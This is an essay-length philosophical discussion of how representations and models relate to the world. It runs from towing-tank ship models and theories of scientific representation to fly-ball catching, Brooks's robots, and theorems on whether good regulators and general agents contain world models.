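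This seems to favour the picture account, on which the belief was false simply because the door was green. But picture theorists also hold that a likeness represents something only if it is of use to somebody, and the woman never used hers. As with the chart on the ship that sank, they have to say that she could have used it, because she would have looked for a blue door if someone had asked her to leave a parcel there. The neuroscientist Donald MacKay, whose work Miłkowski draws on, similarly held that someone who gains information is now "conditionally ready to react differently", even if the occasion never comes.

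An interactive theorist can say that the belief was false because this readiness would have failed when the woman acted on it. But suppose her neighbour was so anxious to please that he would have painted the door blue as soon as he saw her coming. She would then have found a blue door whenever she went to look, so her readiness would never have failed, yet the door was green and she was wrong about it. The theorist can point to other things she might have done, such as telephoning the postman, who had seen the door that morning. This helps only because the postman would have reported the door's actual colour. We consider the call a better test than the visit because the visit would have changed the colour of the door.

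Hutto and Myin can agree that the woman was wrong, since she grew up with language. Their view has more difficulty with a jay that buries an acorn under an oak. A squirrel digs the acorn up, and a hawk kills the jay before it goes back. On their view, the jay was ready to dig in a place that no longer held food, but it wasn't wrong about anything. They can add that its digging would have failed. But then the jay's readiness was already bad before the jay had done anything, because the acorn was gone. Perhaps being wrong takes more than that, such as having the idea of an acorn. If it doesn't, the jay was wrong about its acorn much as the woman was wrong about the door.

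## How scientific models relate to the world

The woman who thought that the back door was blue was wrong by accident, but scientists and engineers often work with representations that they have deliberately made wrong. To find out how powerful an engine a new ship needs, for example, engineers tow a small copy of the hull along a tank and measure the force needed to pull it. The copy differs from the ship in size, speed and weight, and one of the forces on it is badly out of proportion, but the engineers still learn what they wanted to know about the ship.

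### A ship in a tank

According to Marine Link, Canada's National Research Council builds most of its ship models at scales between 1:25 and 1:40. At 1:25, a 150-metre ship becomes a 6-metre model. At 1:10, the model would be 15 metres long, which is too big for the tank. If the ship has to sail at 10 metres per second, or about 19 knots, the engineers need to work out how fast to tow the model.

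A moving ship makes waves that travel along with it. In deep water, the length of such a wave is 2π*V*²/*g*, where *V* is the ship's speed and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. At 10 metres per second the waves are 64 metres long, a little under half the length of the ship. If the engineers towed the model at the same speed, its waves would also be 64 metres long, more than ten times its length. To make the waves 25 times shorter, they have to make *V*² 25 times smaller, so they tow the model at 2 metres per second. Its waves are then 2.6 metres long, the same fraction of its length as the big waves are of the ship's. The ship and the model then have the same Froude number, *V*/√(*gL*), which is 0.26 here, where *L* is the length of the hull.

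Friction between the hull and the water depends on a different quantity, the Reynolds number, *VL*/*ν*, where *ν* is the water's viscosity. *Scale effects and full scale ship hydrodynamics* (Terziev et al., 2022) explains that the forces on a model are in the right proportion only if both numbers match those of the ship. The model is 25 times shorter than the ship and moves five times more slowly, so its Reynolds number is 125 times too small. To match the ship's Reynolds number in the same water, the engineers would have to tow the model at 250 metres per second, about the speed of an airliner, and then its waves would no longer match the ship's.

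William Froude, a British engineer, found a way round this in the nineteenth century. Nguyen and Frigg (2022), in *Scientific Representation*, describe his method. He treated a ship's resistance as the sum of two parts, one from friction and one from making waves, and dealt with each separately. He dragged planks coated with varnish, paraffin wax or tin foil through a tank to find a formula for friction. Engineers now use a later formula, which ITTC's *Resistance tests*, a procedure of the International Towing Tank Conference, gives as

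friction coefficient = 0.075 ÷ (log₁₀ *Re* − 2)²,

where *Re* is the Reynolds number. For our model this comes to 0.0029, and for the ship to about half as much.

Suppose it takes 60 newtons to tow the model. If 7.2 square metres of its hull are under water, the formula gives 42 newtons of friction (ignoring a correction for the shape of the hull), so the other 18 must come from making waves. The ship's waves are 25 times higher, so they press 25 times harder, on 625 times the area. The engineers multiply 18 by 15,625 and get 281,000 newtons. Friction doesn't scale this way, so they calculate the ship's friction directly from the formula and get 328,000 newtons, which brings the total to 609,000. If they had multiplied the whole 60 newtons by 15,625, they would have got 937,500, over 50% more.

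### Likeness in chosen respects

The philosopher Ronald Giere used similarity to explain what makes one thing a model of another, as the block of wood in the tank is a model of this ship. Any two things are similar in some way. A mug and a dog, to use Nguyen and Frigg's example, are similar if both are in East London. So Giere held that scientists have to specify in which respects, and to what degree, a model is similar to the thing it models. The engineers claim that the model has the ship's shape and makes the same pattern of waves at the corresponding speed, but not that it has the ship's colour or friction.

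On this account, the wood is a model of the ship because of the claim, and it is a good model if the claim is true. Nguyen and Frigg imagine a shipbuilder who has no plans of the ship and tows an empty barrel instead. When he sees the ship, he realises that the barrel was a bad model. But it was still a model of that ship, so a model doesn't have to resemble its object.

Nguyen and Frigg think that similarity still leaves out most of how the engineers reason, since the engineers have to run the model at a different speed from the ship and multiply by figures other than the model's scale. They object that one can always find some shared feature afterwards and credit the result to it. This seems unfair to Giere in the case of the waves, because the engineers choose 2 metres per second precisely to get a similar wave pattern, and that similarity justifies multiplying by 15,625. The objection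 is stronger for friction, where the model is unlike the ship in the respect that matters, but the engineers still have to work out the friction on the model to subtract it.

A second answer appeals to shared structure. In *The Scientific Image* (1980), Bas van Fraassen held that a scientific theory succeeds if the results of our measurements are isomorphic to part of one of its models, meaning that their structures match exactly. The ship's wave resistance meets this standard. If the model's wave resistance is twice as high at 2 metres per second as at 1.6, the ship's is twice as high at 10 as at 8. Total resistance doesn't meet it, because friction makes up 70% of the total for the model and only 54% for the ship.

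Some good models can't match their objects one to one. Physicists explain how water boils with a model that has infinitely many parts, although a pan of water has finitely many molecules. Shared structure is also too easy to find, as Newman argued against Russell. By 2008 van Fraassen had concluded that nothing is a representation unless somebody uses it, makes it or takes it as one. His view is close to Giere's, since both rely on what a scientist does with the model.

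### A licence to draw conclusions

Mauricio Suárez proposed that we stop looking for a special relation between model and object. On his account, a model represents something if people direct it at that thing and it allows competent, informed people to draw specific conclusions about it. The conclusions may be false. Ptolemy's model of the heavens represents the solar system because astronomers could validly infer from it that the sun goes round the earth.

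This account covers the ship, the barrel and the boiling water, but it doesn't explain why some conclusions from the tank are true. An engineer who didn't know Froude's work might multiply the 60 newtons by 25 and conclude that 1,500 newtons, roughly the weight of two men, would drive a 150-metre ship at 19 knots. Suárez can say that this engineer isn't informed. But to be informed, the engineer would have to know how the forces on a small hull relate to those on a large one, which is the relation we wanted to understand. Gabriele Contessa complained that, on this account, using a model is as mysterious as soothsaying. Suárez leaves it unexplained on purpose, because he thinks there is nothing general to say about how models represent beyond the plain facts that people aim them at things and reason with them.

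### The key

Nguyen and Frigg try to give a fuller account, which they call DEKI after its four parts: denotation, exemplification, keying up and imputation. First, a model of a ship denotes the ship, as a name denotes a person. Second, the model exemplifies some of its own features, meaning that it has them and draws attention to them. A paint sample in a shop exemplifies its colour but not its weight. In a towing tank, a model hull exemplifies its resistance, but it wouldn't in a travel agent's window. Third, a key converts the exemplified features into others. Fourth, the user attributes the converted features to the ship, perhaps wrongly.

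The key is the most important of the four. Travellers know from the key to the London Underground map that a light blue line stands for the Victoria line, which isn't light blue. In the tank, the key is the rule that multiplies the model's wave resistance by 15,625 to get the ship's. With the right key, engineers can get a true claim about the ship from a feature of the model that the ship doesn't have.

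Even a correct use of the key may lead to a false claim. Sartori (2026), in *Representation and Artefactualism*, compares this to reading a treasure map exactly as the mapmaker intended and finding no treasure under the cross. He separates the question of whether people have read a model correctly from the question of whether the world is as they then take it to be. Studying the model alone can't settle the second question. People who can't examine the object itself have to rely on well-tested theories, other models and whatever else they know.

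Engineers can sometimes compare a model with the object it represents. In the 1870s, Froude had a warship, HMS *Greyhound*, towed at sea to compare her resistance with that of a model. *The Radical Constructivist View of Science* (von Glasersfeld, 2001) borrows Einstein's image of a man trying to work out the mechanism of a watch he can never open. Much of physics may be like this, but engineers can measure ships, and if a method has worked on the ships they measured, that is some reason to trust it on ships not yet built.

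### Something to handle

Tarja Knuuttila and other "artefactualists" think all of these accounts pay too much attention to the relation between the model and its object. They see a model as first of all a tool, which people make for a purpose and learn from by building, changing and testing it. An engineer can shave wax off the bow, tow the hull again and see how the waves change. The material matters too. The Canadian council also tests models in ice, and one of its researchers told Marine Link that if you get the ice's strength and thickness right, "you get the physics for free". Water and ice in a tank obey the same laws as water and ice at sea, so the engineers don't need to be able to solve the equations.

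This account is the closest of the five to the interactive view of knowledge, and it describes the work in the tank well. It also allows for models of things that don't exist, such as a ship whose owners cancel it after the tests. The engineers still learned something by handling that model, though no ship was ever built for it to resemble.

But towing a model teaches the engineers about the model, and they want to know about the ship. A child who plays with a toy boat in the bath also learns by handling it, but doesn't learn what engine a liner needs. The engineers' advantage must come from how the tank relates to the sea. Sartori concludes that the two approaches can be combined. He accepts that models are made objects with uses other than representing, but points out that a model of an unbuilt ship can still portray a ship, as a painting of a dragon portrays a dragon. He thinks people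 need a key when they use a model to find out about something else.

### Spraying electrons

Ian Hacking applied a similar emphasis on handling things to the larger question of whether we should believe in objects that scientists talk about but can't see. A friend told him about an experiment on a tiny ball of niobium, a metal. The experiment was a search for free quarks, according to the London Review of Books' review of Hacking's 1983 book *Representing and Intervening*. The experimenter changed the ball's electric charge by spraying it with positrons to raise the charge or with electrons to lower it. Hacking decided that "if you can spray them then they are real".

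Hacking's essay *Experimentation and scientific realism*, first published in 1982, calls particles such as electrons instruments "not for thinking but for doing". His main example was PEGGY II, a gun that fires electrons whose spins mostly point the same way. Physicists built it to find out whether a certain weak force treats a process and its mirror image alike. Sidzińska's *A Pragmatist Interpretation and Defense of Entity Realism* stresses the order of events in Hacking's argument: the physicists relied on electrons in designing the gun, in order to investigate something else, rather than inferring that electrons exist after seeing the gun work. Hacking added that PEGGY II would keep working even if physicists had to revise their best theory of electrons.

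Hacking thought that arguing about whether theories are true could never settle the matter, because every test of a representation is only another representation. This repeats the copying argument, which proves less than it seems to. But Hacking didn't want to give up representations. He followed Dewey in criticising the spectator theory of knowledge, and blamed the trouble on a "single-minded obsession" with representing at the expense of experiment.

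Realists about theories reply that nobody can believe in electrons without believing anything about them. Alan Musgrave illustrated this by saying that he believed in hobgoblins but had no idea what they did or were like, which he said amounts to believing nothing. Hacking allowed that experimenters need some modest "home truths" about electrons, whatever their theories. Sidzińska argues that a pragmatist can treat home truths as tools too, without supposing that they represent reality correctly. But the home truth that Hacking's friend used, that electrons carry negative charge, was a good tool because it was right about which way spraying them would change the charge on the ball. If electrons carried positive charge, spraying them would have raised it.

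Scientists can also manipulate things that don't exist. Georg Stahl, an eighteenth-century chemist, thought that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston. He thought he could put it back by heating the ash of a metal with charcoal, which turned the ash into metal again. In fact the charcoal was removing oxygen. Axel Gelfert gives a more recent example. Physicists can inject a current of "holes" from one semiconductor material into another, though a hole is a place where an electron is missing, not a particle. The success of Stahl and the physicists showed that a real, repeatable process was taking place, but they needed further evidence to say what it was. There is a great deal of such evidence for electrons, so Hacking's conclusion about them is safe, but spraying them isn't enough to establish it.

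### The yard with the oversized engines

Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science, uses the case of phlogiston against Hacking, but he moves further from the picture account than Hacking did. In the summary of *Realism for Realistic People* (2022), he concentrates on "active knowledge", which is knowing how to do things. He judges it by its "operational coherence" rather than its agreement with the facts. Active knowledge has operational coherence when our activities make sense as plans for achieving our aims. Chang accordingly redefines realism as a commitment to learning as much as we can about realities, which he thinks our minds partly frame.

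The work in the towing tank is coherent in this sense, because choosing the speed, subtracting the friction and scaling up the rest fit together as a way to choose an engine. Engineers at another yard might skip the friction step and multiply the whole 60 newtons by 15,625. They would then believe that the ship needs 9.4 megawatts to overcome the water's resistance, when it needs 6.1. If they ordered an engine to match, the ship would reach 10 metres per second with power to spare. The yard's activities would fit together and achieve its aim, even though its engineers were wrong about the resistance of every ship they built this way.

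Chang could answer that the yard's methods would stop making sense once somebody measured the ship's power use or tried to save money on engines. They probably would, but the reason is that the resistance is 609,000 newtons. *Probing 'operational coherence' in Hasok Chang's pragmatic realism* (2021) argues more generally that coherence, as Chang defines it, is neither necessary nor sufficient for success, and so is too weak to replace correspondence as a guide for scientists.

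Dewulf (2026), in *Chang's Hermeneutic Operational Coherence*, raises a different difficulty. Whether an activity is coherent depends on how the person doing it judges it, and Chang gives people a great deal of freedom in judging. The delighted yard could then be right by its own standards. Chang has safeguards against this, such as ruling out self-deception and requiring a causal link between success and a reality independent of our minds. Dewulf thinks these safeguards conflict with Chang's wish to treat success in science as the same kind of thing as success in daily life, and suggests relying on the community and history of a practice instead. That would help if other yards corrected for friction, but not if they all made the same mistake.

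### Many models of one nucleus

Michela Massimi, another critic of Hacking, offers a middle position that she calls perspectival realism. On her view, scientists always represent things from some point of view, with the instruments and concepts of their time, and often use several models of the same thing. She nevertheless holds, in *Perspectival Realism* (2022), that they learn about a world that doesn't depend on any point of view. She is a realist about phenomena, meaning the stable patterns that people keep finding from different perspectives, rather than about theories or unseen particles.

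One of Massimi's cases is the atomic nucleus. *Perspectival Realism by Michela Massimi*, a review of her book, describes how mineralogists, chemists and others measured how common different isotopes are. Their separate lines of work gave strong evidence for a single pattern throughout the universe. To explain why some nuclei are stable and others aren't, physicists came to use more than one model of the nucleus, including two that can't both be literally true. In one, the nucleus is like a drop of liquid, which accounts for the general trend in how tightly nuclei hold together. In the other, protons and neutrons fill separate levels, which accounts for the exceptional stability of nuclei with certain numbers of them, such as tin with its 50 protons.

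Von Glasersfeld used a similar pair of models, of light as waves and as particles, to show that viable ideas needn't be true. Massimi treats such models as "inferential blueprints", which let people with different expertise work out together what is possible. The pattern of isotopes would be there whichever model physicists preferred. Terziev and colleagues review computer simulations of full-size ships, which avoid the tank's problem with friction but have their own problems with turbulence and a shortage of data to check them against. If a tank and a simulation agree on a ship's resistance, their agreement is good evidence for the same reason as the agreement between the surveyors' tape and light pulse.

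Massimi's caution about unseen particles is harder to justify. If agreement between perspectives is a reason to believe in the pattern of isotopes, it seems to be a reason to believe in protons too, because chemists, particle physicists and doctors who treat tumours with proton beams all rely on protons from different perspectives.

### How a wrong model can give right answers

A more traditional realist can account for deliberate inaccuracy by dividing a model into parts. In a reply to Zoe Drayson, Michael Kirchhoff, who wrote *The Idealized Mind* (2025), defends a realism on which most scientific models combine parts that represent something with idealised parts that don't. This fits the ship example rather well. The waves in the tank represent the ship's waves, while the friction on the model represents nothing, and the engineers subtract it.

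But sometimes an inaccuracy affects the quantity people want to know. Nguyen and Frigg describe a stunt planner who wants a car to jump the gap in a half-open drawbridge. He imagines a perfect sphere leaving a ramp in a vacuum. If the two halves of the bridge measure 60 metres together and stand at 30 degrees, the gap is 8 metres, and Newton's laws give a minimum speed of about 9.5 metres per second. The planner knows that air resistance can only make the jump harder for a real car, so he can truthfully tell the driver that she needs more than 9.5. Here the key converts the sphere's exact minimum speed into a lower limit for the car.

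The DEKI account explains how a false feature of a model can lead to a true claim, but not, by itself, how anyone learns the truth from the model. Nguyen and Frigg leave it to scientists to find the key for each case, and allow almost any operation to serve as one. Suppose an engineer tows the barrel and uses the key "whatever the barrel's resistance, the ship's is 609,000 newtons". He attributes the right figure to the ship, but he can't have learned it from the barrel. Sartori requires the key to be a "proper" one, and this example suggests that a proper key has to reflect how changes to the model would affect the ship. If the engineers give their model a blunter bow and its wave resistance rises by 2 newtons, the ship's would rise by about 31,000 newtons with the same bow. The barrel and its key give 609,000 newtons whatever bow they choose.

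A good key therefore depends on a match between how the model changes and how the ship would change. This match is the shared structure that picture theorists have always relied on, though it needn't extend to the whole model, and the engineers have to know where it stops. Giere and van Fraassen identified what makes the tank informative, and Nguyen and Frigg explain how engineers can use it when the rest of the model is wrong. Suárez's account is compatible with this but doesn't explain it. Knuuttila's account adds how the engineers find the match, by cutting a new bow and towing the hull again. It also explains why they deliberately build a model that is partly wrong. They can't get both the waves and the friction right in one tank, so they build the model to get the waves right, because they can calculate the friction but Froude could not calculate the waves.

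## Whether skilled action needs an inner model

Froude could watch his model in a tank. A baseball player running to catch a high ball also has to deal with something that hasn't happened yet, since the ball will come down several seconds later and perhaps thirty metres away. But any model she has must be in her head. If she can catch the ball without one, much human skill may involve no picture of the things it deals with.

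A natural explanation of how a fielder catches a ball is that she predicts where it will land. *Embodied Cognition is Not What you Think it is* reports Saxberg's proposal that a fielder sees the ball's initial direction, speed and angle, mentally simulates its flight, and goes to where the simulated ball lands. Chodosh and colleagues, whose view appears in *Keeping Your Eyes Continuously on the Ball While Running*, similarly think that a fielder such as Willie Mays looks at the ball, works out where it will come down, runs there at full speed and waits.

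### Keeping the rise steady

The physicist Seville Chapman found a way to do it without predicting anything. Suppose a batter hits the ball at the height of the fielder's eyes, with upward speed *u* and horizontal speed *v*, and that there is no air drag. After *t* seconds the ball is *ut* − *gt*²/2 above her eyes, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. It returns to eye height after *T* = 2*u*/*g* seconds, so we can also write its height as (*gt*/2)(*T* − *t*). To someone standing where it will come down, it is *v*(*T* − *t*) away along the ground, because it has *T* − *t* seconds left to travel at speed *v*. The tangent of its elevation angle is the height divided by that distance:

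(*gt*/2)(*T* − *t*) ÷ *v*(*T* − *t*) = *gt*/2*v*.

The remaining time cancels, and the tangent grows in proportion to the time since the hit. From anywhere else it doesn't. Here are the tangents for a ball that leaves the bat at 20 metres per second upwards and 20 along the ground, and so comes down about 82 metres away:

| Seconds after the hit | At the landing place | 10 m too far back | 10 m too close to the batter |
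|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 1.37 |

*Plant Bioinspired Ecological Robotics* states a rule for catching a fly ball. If the fielder sees the ball's rise slow down, it will drop in front of her and she should run in. If she sees the rise speed up, the ball will go over her head and she should run back.

The rule works for a running fielder too. The tangent is the ball's height above her eyes divided by its horizontal distance from her. As the ball falls back to eye level, that height shrinks to zero. If she has kept the tangent rising, the distance must also have shrunk to zero, so the ball is in front of her face. She doesn't need to know *g*, *v* or the landing place, and the ball doesn't have to follow a parabola. In a wind, the tangent would no longer rise steadily for someone waiting at the landing place, but a runner who keeps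 it rising steadily will still meet the ball.

Chapman's rule covers balls hit straight at the fielder. For balls hit to one side, researchers have added rules such as keeping the ball's horizontal bearing constant, or running so that its image moves in a straight line. According to *Paradoxical popups* (2008), mobile robots and dogs catching Frisbees provide further support for Chapman's rule.

### Balls that break the laws of physics

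It is hard to tell from ordinary catches which method a fielder uses, because all of them bring her to the ball by similar paths. To distinguish the methods, Fink, Foo and Warren (2009) had volunteers catch balls in virtual reality and made some of the balls leave their normal path in mid-flight. A fielder who had already worked out the landing place would have kept running towards the original spot. The volunteers instead ran as the steady-rise rule predicts, and their paths didn't fit the straight-line rule.

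Aguado and López-Moliner (2025), in *The predictive outfielder*, think that fielders do predict, but keep revising the prediction as they run. A fielder who knows the ball's real size can tell its distance from how small it looks. From the distance and the speed at which its elevation grows, she can tell how fast it is rising, and if she knows how quickly things fall, she can tell how long it will stay up. At the start of the flight, the time left is

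2 × size × growth of elevation angle ÷ (*g* × apparent size).

A football 22 cm wide and 40 metres away spans a visual angle of 0.0055 radians. If its angle of elevation grows by 0.43 radians per second, it will be back at eye height in 3.5 seconds.

Gravity appears in this formula but not in the steady-rise rule, so Aguado and López-Moliner varied gravity. In their experiment, 12 people in virtual-reality headsets each ran for 900 balls, with gravity at its normal strength, 10% weaker or 10% stronger. They discarded one person's data. In stronger gravity, people's paths bent further away from the ball's, which fits the prediction account if people expected something closer to normal gravity and so thought they had more time than they did. A simulated runner that followed the steady-rise and bearing rules didn't reproduce this, even with extra adjustable settings. Their own model fitted best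 when it gave the Earth's gravity a weight of 19% and the virtual scene's gravity 81%.

This experiment tested only eleven people, and the balls landed just three metres from where they started, which is a short run for an outfielder. In normal gravity the two accounts predict almost the same paths, so Fink, Foo and Warren's result counts against the idea that fielders predict once and then run, but not against the idea that they predict continuously. Even if Aguado and López-Moliner are right, they attribute only two expectations to the fielder, that balls have a certain size and that things fall at a certain rate. Both can be wrong, as the second was whenever the experimenters altered gravity, and neither is a moving picture of the ball's flight.

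The rule also doesn't explain how fielders decide whether to run at all, a judgement they make all the time. In *When a Fly Ball Is Out of Reach*, Postma, Smith and colleagues (2017) asked whether adding the fielder's top speed and acceleration to the rule could explain this judgement, and concluded that people don't judge whether a ball is catchable in this way.

If fielders do use rules, a model described in *Computational elements of natural vision* may explain why they use these ones. It treats catching as a problem in optimal control, which means choosing the best movements when both seeing and moving are unreliable. Boris Belousov and colleagues, who developed the model, found that the familiar rules are the best strategies when the catcher can watch the ball throughout. When her reactions are slow compared with the length of the flight, the best strategy is to predict the ball's path.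 Fielders may therefore use rules for some catches and prediction for others.

A fielder can learn a good rule from years of practice and follow it without solving the equations for the ball's flight, much as a thermostat keeps a room warm without containing the engineer's calculations. This is a reply to a picture theorist who might say that the rule works only because somebody solved those equations. Belousov and his colleagues did solve them, and their model explains why practice would tend to produce this rule.

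### Herbert and the cans

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, thought that intelligent behaviour in general could work like this. Other roboticists usually had their machines build a description of the room, use it to plan a movement, and then carry out the movement. If someone moved a chair in the meantime, the plan was out of date. Brooks instead built robots from simple layers, each connecting sensors to motors. One layer kept the robot from hitting things and another made it wander about. In *Intelligence without representation* (1991) he argued that such a robot needs no inner description because it can use the world as its own best model. The world is always up to date and leaves nothing out, so the robot only has to look often enough.

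Herbert, the can-collecting robot, shows how much a robot can do without an inner model. One part of it scanned for cans and drove until a can was in front of the arm, without sending the arm a message. The part that controlled the arm monitored the wheels and reached out when they stopped. The fingers closed whenever something broke a beam of light between them. The same reflex would work on a can that somebody held out to the robot, even though no plan covered that case.

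Brooks was right that a robot can often look instead of remembering, but it can look only at what is there. To learn from the world what would happen if it did something, it has to do it. Herbert never had to plan ahead because it had only one job. The carrier plans her trips on paper because trying something is sometimes a bad way to find out what would happen.

### Every good regulator

Twenty years before Brooks's paper, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby proved a much weaker result than the one stated in the title of their 1970 paper, *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*. People still quote the title as if the paper had ruled out a skilled controller without a model.

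A regulator, in Conant and Ashby's sense, detects what state a system is in and responds, and the state and the response together fix an outcome. For example, a greenhouse controller might detect whether the day is cold, mild or hot, and be able to heat, wait or open the vents. Heating on a cold day, waiting on a mild one and opening the vents on a hot one all give 20 degrees, while other combinations give other temperatures. Conant and Ashby count a regulator as good if its outcomes are as predictable as possible. They measure this by entropy, −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability of each outcome. A controller that gives 20 degrees every day has an entropy of zero, while one that gives 15, 20 and 25 degrees equally often has an entropy of 1.58 bits.

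Suppose that on cold days the controller sometimes runs the heater and sometimes lights the lamps. If these gave different temperatures, it could make the outcome more predictable by always choosing the action that led to the more common temperature. So in the best controllers both actions give the same temperature, and switching between them achieves nothing. The simplest of the best controllers therefore makes one response to each kind of day. In *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026), the theorem is that the simplest of the best regulators must be a "homomorphic image" of the system.

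That only means that each state of the system has one response assigned to it, which is weaker than the shared structure that picture theorists talk about. The order of the marks on the carrier's strip matches the order of the towns, but the controller's use of the heater and vents doesn't have to reflect the order or closeness of cold, mild and hot days. If the greenhouse had walls so thick that waiting kept it at 20 degrees in any weather, the simplest good controller would always wait, and it would still be a model of the weather by Conant and Ashby's definition.

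The theorem also covers only the simplest optimal regulators, not every good one. It assumes that the regulator already knows the state of the system, which is often the difficult part. Its measure of success is low entropy, meaning predictable outcomes, but these can be bad, as in a greenhouse that freezes every night. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, remark that it takes some imagination to draw the popular lesson from what Conant and Ashby proved.

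### The doctor on a new ward

Richens and Everitt set out to prove a result that justifies the title. They consider someone who has to make good decisions both in familiar surroundings and after those surroundings have changed, when she is told what has changed but has no chance to practise.

One of their examples is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have all had some treatment. Adding some numbers shows how the proof works. Suppose half the patients on her old ward have an infection. Isolating an infected patient does 3 units of good and isolating a healthy one wastes 1, so isolating everyone is worthwhile if more than a quarter are infected. She then hears about wards where some of the patients have had a vaccine that rules out the infection. If a fifth have had it, 40% are still infected and she should isolate everyone. If more than half have had it, fewer than a quarter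 are infected and she should not. An onlooker who knows what each decision is worth, and sees her switch at exactly one half, can infer that she is treating the original infection rate as one half.

Her decisions can also show what she treats as cause and what as effect. Suppose the infection gives people a rash, and she hears of a ward where a cream has cleared up every rash. If she had only learned to isolate people with rashes, she would now isolate nobody there. If she still isolates people there as before, she is treating the rash as an effect of the infection and not as its cause.

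Richens and Everitt prove that this can be done in general. If an agent makes the best possible decisions under every change of this sort, and under every mixture of such changes, one can reconstruct from its decisions which variables affect which, and how strongly, for everything that bears on how well the decisions turn out. The exceptions are finely balanced cases, such as when a variable alters how much the results vary but not their average. If the decisions are slightly worse than the best, the reconstruction is slightly wrong and may miss weak causes. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that anyone with a correct causal model can find the best decisions.

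No real doctor copes with every possible change in circumstances, so a doctor doesn't need a complete model. The theorem also applies only when the decision doesn't change the circumstances that matter. For example, isolating a patient doesn't change whether he is infected. This condition excludes most skilled action, including running for a ball.

### Reading the odds off a robot

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) challenge Brooks's claim in *General agents contain world models*, which considers action over many steps. Their agent acts in a world with a finite number of states. It can see which state it is in, has at least two actions, and can get from any state to any other. From a given state, each action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. Given the same goal and history, the agent always chooses the same action.

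A goal is a chain of steps, such as "get to the gate, then push it, then be on the other side", or a choice between several such chains. A goal's depth is the number of steps in its longest chain. An agent is competent up to depth *n* if, for every goal of that depth or less, its chance of success is at least 1 − *δ* times the best possible chance. If *δ* is 0.1, its chance of success is at least 90% of the best possible. The definition places no conditions on how the agent is built or trained.

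The proof recovers the world's probabilities from the agent's choices between bets. Suppose a robot delivers parcels through a gate that sticks and opens on 70% of pushes. Its goal is either to turn left first and then have the gate open at most *r* times in ten pushes, or to turn right first and then have it open more than *r* times. The robot can't influence the gate, so it can only choose the better bet. When *r* is 6, turning right succeeds 65% of the time. When *r* is 7, turning left succeeds 62% of the time. A robot that always chooses the better bet will therefore switch from right to left when *r* goes from 6 to 7, and anyone who sees this can infer that the gate opens on between 65% and 74% of pushes. With a hundred pushes, the range narrows to about one percentage point.

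A robot that sometimes makes the worse choice gives a blurrier answer. If *P* is the true probability, the estimate is never further from it than

√(2*P*(1 − *P*) ÷ ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))).

For the gate, with *δ* at 0.1 and goals 101 steps deep, this comes to about 7 percentage points. With goals a hundred times as deep, it falls to 0.7 points. Even an agent that often fails must therefore have accurate odds if it can pursue long enough goals. But it needn't know much about rare events. If something happens once in a thousand tries, an agent with the same *δ* and 101-step goals can be off by nearly five in a thousand, so it could treat the event as impossible.

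Richens and colleagues also tried this on agents trained in small random worlds with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem did not guarantee that the recovered odds would be accurate. They were still fairly accurate on average, and improved as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

However, Richens and colleagues also prove that nobody can learn anything about a probability from the choices of an agent that only cares about the next step, even if all its choices are perfect. To get through the gate on the next move, the robot only has to know that pushing works better than knocking, so it would push whether pushing worked 90% of the time or 2%.

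Neither result applies to the fielder, who has a single goal that takes several seconds and many steps. A rule can work very well for that goal without helping her decide where to stand to photograph the ball at its highest point, or predict whether it will clear the fence. The theorem is therefore compatible with Chapman's rule, but it conflicts with Brooks's larger claim, since a robot that could do almost any task in the office would have to act in ways that depend on how likely different events there are.

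Ordinary choices can have the same form as bets on how often a gate opens. Richens and colleagues describe a maintenance robot that can either repair a machine itself or look for an engineer. The better option depends on how likely each step of the repair is to succeed, so a creature that makes many such choices well is in effect betting on the odds. Without such cases, the theorem might seem to assume what it proves, because someone who always wins bets about the gate obviously knows how often it opens. It might also seem to apply to few creatures, since few ever face explicit bets.

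Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, shows that much simpler bets are enough. One bet gives the robot a choice between the gate opening three times in a row and the gate sticking on a single try. If the gate has a 70% chance of opening, the robot should choose the three openings, which have a 34% chance against 30% for sticking. Four openings in a row have only a 24% chance, so the robot should bet on sticking instead. These two choices already place the gate's chance of opening between 68% and 72%. Cifuentes extends the result to agents that choose partly at random, provided that *δ* is less than a half, and to agents that can't fully see what state they are in.

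Cifuentes points out an odd consequence of extending the theorem to agents that can't fully observe the world. The theorem holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. In the proof, the best agent carefully chooses a bet at the start, then moves at random until the bet is won or lost. It may win without being able to tell. Cifuentes adds that if the goals concerned only what the agent can observe, an agent could achieve them perfectly without knowing the underlying world.

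### Whose model is it?

An observer can calculate the odds of the gate from the robot's choices, but it doesn't follow that anything inside the robot stands for the gate. Richens and colleagues say they have proved that the agent's choices encode a model, not that the agent uses the model to plan, and they make no claim about what the agent knows. Someone could build a robot that looked up the right answer to every bet in a list, and an observer could calculate the same 70% from its choices.

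In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (2025), Virgo, Biehl and colleagues accept that the observer plays a part, and build their theorem around it. Consider a thermostat that turns the heater on when the room falls to 19 degrees and off when it reaches 20, in a room that warms or cools by half a degree between readings. After the system settles, the room is between 18.5 and 20 degrees whenever the heater is on, and between 19 and 20.5 whenever it is off. An observer can therefore treat "heater on" as the belief that the room is in the first range, and "heater off" as the belief that it is in the second. As readings come in, the thermostat switches between these beliefs in a way that fits what a person with the same evidence could reasonably conclude. Virgo and colleagues prove that an observer can interpret anything that keeps itself or its surroundings within acceptable limits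 in this way, however complicated it is and however little it can sense.

This does cover every good regulator, but partly because it requires so little. Even a doorstop counts, since it keeps a door where people want it. Because it has only one state, the observer has to attribute to it a single, unchanging belief that all is well and will stay so. Virgo and colleagues call such a model trivial, and contrast the doorstop with a detective whose beliefs change with each clue. They think most creatures lie in between. The robots and simulated animals that seem to do without models are then no exception to the theorem, because their models may be nearly trivial.

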